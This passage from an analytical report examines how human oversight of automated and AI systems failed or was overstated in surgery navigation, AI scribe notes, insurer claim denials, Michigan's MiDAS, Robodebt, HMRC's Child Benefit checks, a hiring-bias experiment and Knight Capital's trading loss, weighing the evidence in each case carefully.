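None of these evaluations shows that a missed alert killed anyone. They compare the model's scores with patients' diagnoses, and a doctor may have recognised the sepsis without an alert. The model's benefit is also uncertain, because many evaluations use each patient's highest score, which can credit the model with an alert that came after doctors had started treatment.

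### Guidance during sinus surgery

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks. The surgeon can check the system's output by comparing the screen with the view through the endoscope.

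Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) counts reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a system that tracks surgical instruments. The FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in about three years before AI was added to the system, and has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of these cases allegedly involved the system misinforming surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked fluid from around the brain, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

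Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. They don't include the number of operations, and if surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the rate per operation would be the same. The location errors may also be unrelated to the machine-learning feature. An FDA recall entry describes a version of the TruDi software that displayed the tip of one surgical instrument in the wrong place, but it doesn't name AI as the cause.

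Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the claims and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" connecting the system or its AI to any injury. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the device. He had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent by 2024. One patient alleges that he warned the company of unresolved problems before it added the AI, but Reuters couldn't confirm this.

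Even if the display was wrong, that would not establish automation bias. If blood or swelling hides the landmark that would reveal the error, the surgeon may have no other way to check the display, and paying closer attention would not help.

### What recalls and injury reports leave out

In a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarised by Reuters, researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. Forty-three per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

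A recall doesn't mean that a patient was harmed or that the AI was at fault, and a company that quickly finds and fixes a software error may deserve some credit. But the timing of the recalls is a concern because most AI devices reach the market without being tested on patients. Their makers can instead cite an older device, which may have had no AI. Some faults will therefore appear only in ordinary care, where the clinician is the first person who could notice them.

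Injury reports are a poor record of whether clinicians checked an AI's output. Between 2021 and October 2025, Reuters found, the FDA received at least 1,401 reports about devices on its list of AI products. About 115 of them mention software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern a hardware fault, such as a loose cable, or an AI error that the person filing the report didn't recognise. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that they can't establish blame on their own.

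At least 16 reports said that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to how the data appeared on screen, and had told the FDA that some involved "user confusion". That phrase could describe a doctor who trusted a wrong reading, misread a correct one, or never found the right screen, and each of these problems would need a different remedy.

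Adverse-event systems seldom record whether the clinician saw the output, believed it or overrode it. They also tend to miss errors that clinicians catch, because with nobody hurt there seems to be nothing to report. To estimate how often over-reliance harms patients, we would need to know how often clinicians used the system, how often it was wrong, how often they followed the wrong output, and how often that led to an injury. The reports contain an incomplete count of the injuries and almost nothing on the rest. Ten injuries would be a rate of one in 2,000 if there were 20,000 operations, but one in 20,000 if there were 200,000. We therefore don't know how often this kind of harm occurs, and it could be more or less common than the number of reports suggests.

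### False details in medical notes

An AI scribe records a consultation and uses a language model to turn it into a structured note, which the doctor is supposed to check. An error in the note may have no effect that day but still affect the patient's care months later.

Suppose a doctor talks to a patient by telephone about stomach pain, and the AI scribe adds "no masses found", a phrase common in such notes. The doctor reads through 25 notes at the end of the day and signs this one because the phrase sounds like something he would write. A month later, a second doctor reads the note, believes that her colleague examined the patient's abdomen and felt nothing unusual, and decides that a scan can wait. She repeats the finding in her referral letter, so it now appears under two doctors' names. She thinks she is trusting a colleague and may not know that software wrote the note, which makes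 this different from automation bias in the ordinary sense.

In London in 2025, an AI-written summary put a false diabetes diagnosis in a patient's record. Such an entry can lead to screening invitations and reminders, and each new document makes the diagnosis look better established.

The most detailed official evidence comes from the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), which examined how the province approved 20 vendors of AI scribes. Each vendor's scribe processed the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals compared the notes with what the speakers had said.

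| Error in the test notes | Vendors (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests | 9 |
| Named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one note | 17 |
| Missed some or all of those details in both notes | 6 |

One of the fabricated statements was that there were "no masses found", which nobody had discussed in the recordings.

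These figures count vendors, so they don't mean that 60 per cent of notes contain the wrong drug. With only two recordings, one hard-to-hear drug name could have caused all 12 errors. But the test may also have overstated the scribes' accuracy. Vendors produced their notes offline, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result, although they signed a statement that the notes were unedited.

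Accuracy made little difference to which vendors won approval. It was worth 20 of 530 points, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. A vendor needed 371 points to pass, but there was no minimum score for accuracy, so it could have scored zero for the accuracy of its notes and still passed.

Doctors were responsible for checking the notes. OntarioMD, which helped evaluate the vendors, issued guidelines telling them to do so, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended making this confirmation mandatory. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, agreed to explore whether that was feasible and to set minimum scores in future, but refused to give accuracy, security and bias controls more weight.

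Critics thought the audit was unfair. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), said that it evaluated scribes from 2024, that newer ones are better, and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". Doctors made similar points to JMIR, a publisher of digital-health research. The objection about age is reasonable, because language models have improved quickly. Deployments may well assume review, but that objection is weaker because the audit measured errors before any doctor had seen the notes and doesn't report how many of those errors doctors would have caught. For the same reason, it doesn't establish that any patient was harmed.

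Some of these errors are also much easier to catch than others. A doctor can compare the drug in the note with the prescription, and he might notice a referral he never made. But to catch a missing detail, he has to remember that the patient mentioned it, perhaps after seeing 20 other patients.

Checking also uses up some of the time a scribe saves. One doctor told JMIR that his scribe gets him home 30 minutes earlier. That figure may already allow for reading the notes. If it doesn't, and he sees 25 patients a day, spending 72 seconds checking each note would cancel the saving.

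### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A wrong note can mislead a doctor, but insurers' software affects patients more directly, because a denial can leave them to pay for care themselves or go without it.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had used a system called PxDx to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of about 1.2 seconds on each. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* describes the process as using AI. The name PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", suggests a simpler system that compares the treatment with the patient's diagnosis, which fixed rules can do.

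Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. The 1.2 seconds is an average, so some claims may have received more time than others. A doctor who spent ten minutes on a batch of 500 would have the same average, and might have read ten files properly and approved the other 490 denials unseen. However the time was divided, hardly any patient's file could have received a medical review.

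Some of those denials were probably correct. If a plan doesn't cover a test for a certain diagnosis, software can determine that without a doctor. But Cigna's terms required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In spring 2025, a federal judge in California cited that requirement when he let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go forward. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims for denied benefits because none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough facts, but he allowed them to try again.

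Cigna has disputed whether PxDx affected the people suing. It submitted a sworn statement from one of its doctors, and the judge accepted that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. On 12 August, a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another plaintiff, leaving two who hope to represent a larger class. No court has decided whether Cigna's use of PxDx was unlawful.

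### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The claims against UnitedHealth concern nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients. A proposed class action filed in November 2023 calls the tool AI and alleges that UnitedHealth used its estimates to cut off payment.

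Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* summarises the complaint's account of the two patients. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle. After about two and a half weeks of therapy, UnitedHealth decided he could safely go home, although his therapist's notes described paralysed and weak muscles. It rejected his appeal, and he paid about $150,000 for care over the next year, until he died. Dale Tetzloff had a stroke, and his doctor recommended 100 days of care. UnitedHealth covered 20 days, and then 40 after an appeal.

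UnitedHealth says there was no automated decision to check. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum, quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, said that the tool helps staff tell families and providers what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Even if a physician makes every decision, the estimate may still determine nearly all of them if staff are penalised for departing from it. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, that is less than five hours, though staff would have had more freedom in any one case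 if the target applied to an average over many patients.

The lawsuit's best-known figure, a "90 per cent error rate", needs care. It is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint says that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. Official data are available for a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a nursing facility at all. The inspector general of the US health department examined it in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The review covered 19 companies in June 2024, and PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care, gives its main figures. For every 10,000 denials, the two sets of figures give:

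| | Lawsuit against UnitedHealth | Inspector general's review |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who appealed | 20 | 1,800 |
| Successful appeals | 18 | 1,710 |
| Denials with no appeal | 9,980 | 8,200 |

If every appeal was decided correctly, the lawsuit's figures are compatible with anything from 18 to 9,998 wrong denials in 10,000. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the 90 per cent too high for denials in general. But very ill patients may be unable to appeal, however strong their case is. The inspector general's figures are more informative because many more people appealed. They imply that at least 17 per cent of denials were overturned, though some of those appeals may have succeeded because the patient's doctor sent better documents the second time.

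DistilINFO reports that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict, handled about half the requests in the review and denied 14 per cent of them. It also reports that insurers reversed 97 per cent of naviHealth's denials on appeal. But these figures don't link the denials to nH Predict, which estimates the length of a stay.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the surviving claims in the case are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The order cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suspicious, but other policies may have changed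 around the same time, and the court left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

In May, magistrate judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue, among other theories, that members overpaid because they bought a review process they didn't get (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026). On that theory, they could win damages without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong. Humana, another insurer, faces a separate suit over nH Predict, and a judge let part of it proceed in August 2025 (BenefitsPRO, 2025).

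### What a signature shows

In each of these insurance cases, the company can probably produce a doctor's name for most denials. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight describes how an insurer's software may queue thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers look at the complex cases, glance at the others and approve the batch, and the system then stores a reviewer's name and a time for every case. Knight writes for CureIS Healthcare, which sells software to health plans, but her description is consistent with the PxDx figures.

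The stored name, like the payments reviewer's click on "confirm", shows only that someone approved the decision. It doesn't show which documents the reviewer opened, what was on her screen, or whether her manager would have accepted a different answer. Knight adds that the underlying data change, so months later a company may be unable to reconstruct what the reviewer could have seen. The confirmation that Ontario's auditor wants from doctors would have the same weakness if they only had to tick a box, though it might prompt some of them to read the note.

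The Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents including training material, records of its internal AI review board, and performance evaluations and disciplinary records for the naviHealth coordinators and medical directors who recommended how much care patients should get. These could show whether the company disciplined people for departing from the estimate. If it did, a physician's signature on a denial will be weak evidence of independent judgment. UnitedHealth's account will be much easier to believe if reviewers often departed from the estimate without being punished.

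## What happened when automated decisions on benefits and credit were barely reviewed?

Michigan's unemployment agency often had no named reviewer for its decisions, unlike the health insurers. For nearly two years, the agency used software to accuse people of fraud, issue the notices and begin collecting the money. No investigator had looked at the file in almost two-thirds of the cases the agency later rechecked.

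### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to claimants in October 2013. It was rule-based. As the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan put it in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and ran on "logic trees", which are fixed sequences of if-then questions. Another opinion in the same litigation, vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, describes how it got from a mismatch in the records to an accusation:

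1. MiDAS compared employers' records with what the claimant had reported, and flagged a discrepancy as possible misrepresentation.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply.
3. If she chose one of certain answers, it found that she had committed fraud. It did the same if she didn't reply.
4. It could then end her benefits and demand repayment with penalties.

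A member of staff could carry out any stage except producing the questionnaire, but the software could also complete the whole sequence alone.

A claimant's failure to answer a MiDAS questionnaire was poor evidence of fraud. MiDAS sent the questionnaires only through claimants' online accounts and went back over six years of claims, so some went to accounts that people had stopped using, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted. In a hypothetical case where 10 per cent of flagged claimants had committed fraud, 70 per cent of those ignored the questionnaire, and 60 per cent of the honest claimants never saw it, a missing reply would raise the probability of fraud only from 10 per cent to between 11 and 12 per cent.

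The agency switched off automatic findings in August 2015 and later rechecked the old ones, with these results:

| Review | Who made the finding | Findings rechecked | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch, 2016 | Software alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Interim count, May 2017 | Software with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final count, August 2017 | Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final count, August 2017 | Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

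The best-known figure is the 93 per cent that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported for the first batch. It isn't comparable with the 44 per cent, which comes from the later, larger review in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The comparable figure from that review, for software alone, is 85 per cent. If the final count includes the first batch, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the remaining automatic findings, a lower rate than in the first batch.

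The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money she wasn't entitled to but had not intended fraud. The 85 per cent is therefore the share of fraud accusations that were wrong, and the share of claimants who owed nothing would be lower.

The error rate was half as high among the cases that went to investigators, but their review may not be the reason, because cases were not assigned to them at random. If the software referred the cases that looked most like fraud, that group would have contained fewer errors even if the investigators had approved every case without reading it.

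The figures also leave out every case that an investigator cleared, because the review covered only people who had received a fraud penalty. If 100 referred cases were as weak as the automatic ones, 85 would be false accusations and 15 would be real frauds. Investigators would have had to clear about 73 of the 85, a reviewer detection rate of 86 per cent, to bring the share of wrong findings down to 44 per cent. The 44 per cent figure is therefore consistent with investigators having caught most of the errors or none of them.

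The final count shows that about 9,900 wrong findings got past an investigator. One likely reason is that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had averaged claimants' quarterly wages instead of finding out when they earned them. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published by the agency, reports that this happened in 72 per cent of the reversals in the interim count. An investigator who worked from the same average would have repeated the software's mistake. The 72 per cent figure is a little hard to reconcile with the agency's later statement that most reversals involved real overpayments, but the interim count left out the fully automatic cases.

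Since August 2015, only trained staff have made fraud findings. Blanchard, a lawyer for the claimants, told Metro Times that staff were now applying many of the same "abusive standards" the computer had. He had an interest in saying so, but the complaint is plausible because having staff make the decisions doesn't by itself fix bad rules.

By August 2017, Michigan's unemployment agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people can in most circumstances sue the state for damages when its officers violate their constitutional rights, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency has awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

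### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's government centred a national scheme on averaging. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people from July 2015 to November 2019, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. Robodebt divided the annual figure evenly across the year and treated any difference from the fortnightly reports as undeclared income.

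In a simplified example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while claiming. Averaging her earnings over the year gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. The example assumes a benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 (the real rules and rates were different).

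| Per fortnight | While working (13 fortnights) | While claiming (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | No claim | A$200 |
| False overpayment | None | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false overpayment adds up to A$5,200, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings while she was working, but that doesn't reduce the false debt, because she received no benefit then.

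The errors don't cancel for someone who claims all year, either. With the same earnings, she should receive nothing in the 13 working fortnights and A$600 in each of the others, or A$7,800 in total. Averaging would give her A$200 in all 26 fortnights, or A$5,200, and produce a false debt of A$2,600. The totals differ because her benefit can't fall below zero, however much she earns in a fortnight. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady wages, so a test on full-time employees would have found nothing wrong. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that students were particularly exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

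Before Robodebt, an official investigated the mismatch. Robodebt reduced that investigation and calculated many people's "overpayments" automatically, as Austaxpolicy describes. It too was fixed-rule software. The public inquiry into the scheme, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, describes business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". An official who asked for payslips would have seen the problem in the example, but one who checked only the division would have approved the debt, because A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000.

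In February 2015, before the scheme began, the Social Services Minister, Scott Morrison, signed a minute with a warning that averaging might require a change in the law, according to LSJ. The proposal to Cabinet left out both the legal problem and the plan to use averaging, and the inquiry later found it misleading.

Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016. An academic who wrote about averaging in 2017 recalls in Austaxpolicy thinking at the time that Centrelink, the benefits agency, "couldn't possibly have done that". Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued even though tribunal members struck down averaging in numerous individual cases. Each ruling could cancel one person's debt while the formula stayed in use for everyone else. Deanna Amato, another target of the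 scheme, brought a test case in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme from August 2022, concluded that the department's averaging did not produce accurate results. In her July 2023 report, she called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". She heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

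The cause is very firmly established, because Holmes had legal powers, 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 government documents. Automation bias explains little of what happened, because few officials were in a position to be misled by the software on an individual case. Ministers and senior officials had chosen the formula and kept it after others told them it was wrong.

### Child Benefit and the flights out

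HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped Child Benefit payments to thousands of families who were entitled to them, even though a person made each decision. About 6.9 million families receive the benefit, and some keep claiming after they move abroad. To find them, HMRC asked the Home Office, which holds international travel records, to identify claimants who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more.

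Both departments knew that the records couldn't prove where anyone lived. The records came mainly from details that airlines submit before departure, so a cancelled trip could look like one that had been taken. They covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned.

In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore looked for signs of a continuing UK job in Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which employers file when they pay wages. If they found any, they let the payments continue. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC moved this check to the end of the process when it expanded the exercise in August 2025. The experienced staff weren't available in time, and HMRC thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. According to a minister's answer to UK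 Parliament (2025), however, HMRC left the check out "to streamline the process".

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared through PAYE before any suspension | 527 | 0 |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Claimants later confirmed eligible | 1,411 (39% of suspensions) | About 14,400 (61%) |
| Claimants found ineligible | 2,245 (61%) | About 9,300 (39%) |

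HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), gave the rollout figures to Parliament's Treasury Committee. They are as of 27 July 2026, when about 100 enquiries were still open.

Dropping the check explains only part of the damage. When HMRC brought back a simpler version in autumn 2025, it automatically restored payments to 5,327 families, a little over a third of the eligible families affected. The other 9,000 or so would probably have lost their payments anyway, because HMRC suspended payments before making enquiries. It had done the same in the pilot, which also stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families. Officials still judged the pilot a success, mainly because of the losses it had prevented.

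The Home Office data also now covered five years of possible absences instead of 12 months, a change that went unnoticed until the rollout was under way. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes Sharna Vincent, whose family booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 and couldn't go because of a serious illness. HMRC's letter reached her two years later. With only 12 months of data, the check would probably have missed that booking.

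Northern Ireland had the worst results. Families there often fly out of a UK airport, return through Dublin and drive home across a border where the Home Office doesn't record crossings. Of the 826 claimants HMRC investigated there, 744 (90 per cent) were eligible. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs the pilot had probably included only about 140 Northern Ireland cases, too few to reveal the problem. That explanation isn't very convincing, because if 90 per cent of those claimants were also eligible, that would be about 126 people, and anyone who had broken the results down by region would have seen the problem.

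HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because its staff made each suspension by hand. That may be accurate, but suspension was the standard first step for every case that passed a few basic checks, and staff only later consulted the system that held the evidence most likely to contradict the travel record. Even a member of staff who paid full attention to a case could have had little reason not to suspend the payment.

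The share of wrongful suspensions is less certain than the table suggests. It may be too high, because after the complaints began, HMRC let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents, and may have cleared some who had left. HMRC also ended payments to people who didn't reply, which could make the share too low. Most of them had probably gone abroad, but some may not have received the letter or may have given up on the form, which had 73 questions for people who had travelled to most European countries.

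HMRC's own totals also changed. It reported more than 3,600 confirmed eligible in November 2025, and 17,048 with payments resumed in January. By March it had found that its count included cases it had never opened, and it cut the eligible figure to 13,700, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Successful challenges and late evidence have since raised that figure.

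Marks apologised, and HMRC backdated the payments of everyone it confirmed as eligible. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. That low figure is weak evidence of low harm, since claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get anything. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million.

The exercise restarted in March 2026, with the PAYE check restored as the first step and ferry and rail journeys included in the data. Families now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything. By late July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of those claimants ineligible. The final share could be higher. In the first rollout, families who could prove their eligibility tended to finish first, so only 8 per cent of claimants whose cases had closed by December were ineligible.

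### Professionals overseeing a biased recommendation

None of these agencies gave a reviewer both an AI recommendation and the facts needed to judge it. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre did so in an experiment on hiring and lending, where human oversight is meant partly to stop software from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

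The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. Each added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to repay. They then trained machine-learning models on the results. The "generic" models used applicants' gender and nationality along with their age, education, income and interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

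Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 saw the fair model's grades and 477 saw the generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the grades might lead them to discriminate. Everyone earned more if the applicants they picked did well at the sums or repaid more of the loan.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, which was discriminatory. Without AI, they tended to prefer women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into a preference for men. The generic model also made them more likely to choose Germans over Italians, and the fair model didn't remove the nationality bias.

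Yet they followed both models only weakly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report that they found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and found no automation bias.

Weak influence can reverse a result if it consistently favours one side. Suppose professionals choose the woman in 53 of 100 choices between a man and a woman. If software recommends the man in 90 of those choices and changes the professional's mind in just eight, they choose the woman only 45 times and the man 55 times, so the outcome now favours men.

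The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and "may even perpetuate it". The first claim follows from the results, but the second depends on what the overseen decisions are compared with. Professionals using the generic model made choices that were worse for women than those of professionals working alone, but probably much better for women than the model's own choices, because they followed it so loosely. They followed the fair model about as loosely, so their overrides don't look like an attempt to correct discrimination.

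The researchers had pointed out the bias, so the experiment doesn't show that participants failed to notice it. Some may have judged that gender and nationality did predict performance. The generic models were right about 91 or 92 per cent of the time and the fair ones 84.5 per cent. The researchers had no separate test data, however, and warn that such figures may be too optimistic. Most participants would have earned more by following either model than they did from their own choices, so they had no financial reason to resist the discriminatory one.

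A real loan officer has more at stake than a few euros, and she may answer to a compliance department. That could make her more careful either to avoid discrimination or to do what her employer wants. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, people described their role as representing the employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never found out whether its recommendations or their own decisions had been right.

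## What happened when trading, pricing and compliance systems ran with little checking?

A loan officer can usually question a recommendation before any money moves, but trading software can complete more than a thousand trades a second, so a person who spots a mistake within minutes may be too late. Banks and brokers therefore rely on automatic limits as well as staff who watch the results. Regulators have described in detail how these safeguards failed at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, and how Starling Bank for years screened its customers against only about 1 per cent of the people on a sanctions list. All three failures happened before 2025, and the regulators describe conventional software in each case, with no mention of machine learning.

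### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the router's failure back nine years:

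1. In 2003, Knight Capital stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers.
2. In 2005, it moved the part of the code that counted the shares already traded. Without that count, nothing would stop Power Peg when an order was complete. Knight Capital didn't retest it.
3. In July 2012, it installed new code that reused the flag (an on/off setting attached to an order) that had once started Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.
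4. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after it had already filled the customers' orders.

Knight Capital's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The company ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

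In the 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system at Knight Capital sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". The firm hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. The SEC reasonably describes them as an opportunity to fix the fault in time, but reading one might not have been enough. Power Peg had been out of use for nine years, so the news that it was disabled could have sounded normal. Staff would have found it much harder to dismiss an email saying that one server still had the old code.

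Senior staff noticed the huge positions building up once trading began, so inattention explains little of what happened next. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also didn't display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. The account where the shares were accumulating had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second, so only an automatic block could have enforced the limit.

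Technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Undoing the latest change is a common response to a fault, but Power Peg was still on those servers, so the flag now started it there as well. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses, but Knight Capital had given its staff no guidance on when to do that.

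### The market-access rule

The SEC charged Knight Capital with breaching the market-access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which took effect in July 2011. The rule requires brokers that can send orders directly to exchanges to limit the damage those orders could do to themselves and to the market.

| What the rule requires | What Knight Capital had |
|---|---|
| Automatic limits that block orders once the firm's exposure is too high | Position limits for some trading groups, but no firm-wide limit that could stop the router |
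| Controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders | Checks before orders reached the router, but no comparison of the orders leaving it with those entering it |
| A written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate document |
| Regular reviews of whether the controls are effective | Reviews that didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned |
| A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate saying only that the company had "processes" to comply |

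The certificate was worded incorrectly by accident, and the chief executive didn't notice. Eight senior employees had signed off a supporting report that contained a similar mistake. This looks like rubber-stamping, although the SEC accepts that all of them believed the company complied, and a correctly worded certificate wouldn't have stopped the router.

Knight Capital already had reason to check its systems more closely because of an earlier pricing error. In October 2011, after a weekend test of the company's recovery systems, one of its trading desks kept using the test data to quote prices when the market opened on Monday, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send out wrong orders.

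Knight Capital paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to have an independent consultant review its software development and risk controls. It settled without admitting or denying the findings, but the technical cause is well established because the SEC identified the server, the code and the missed installation. The SEC says a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. This claim is more convincing than most made with hindsight, because the reviewer would only have had to confirm that all eight servers had the same code.

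### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of share index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

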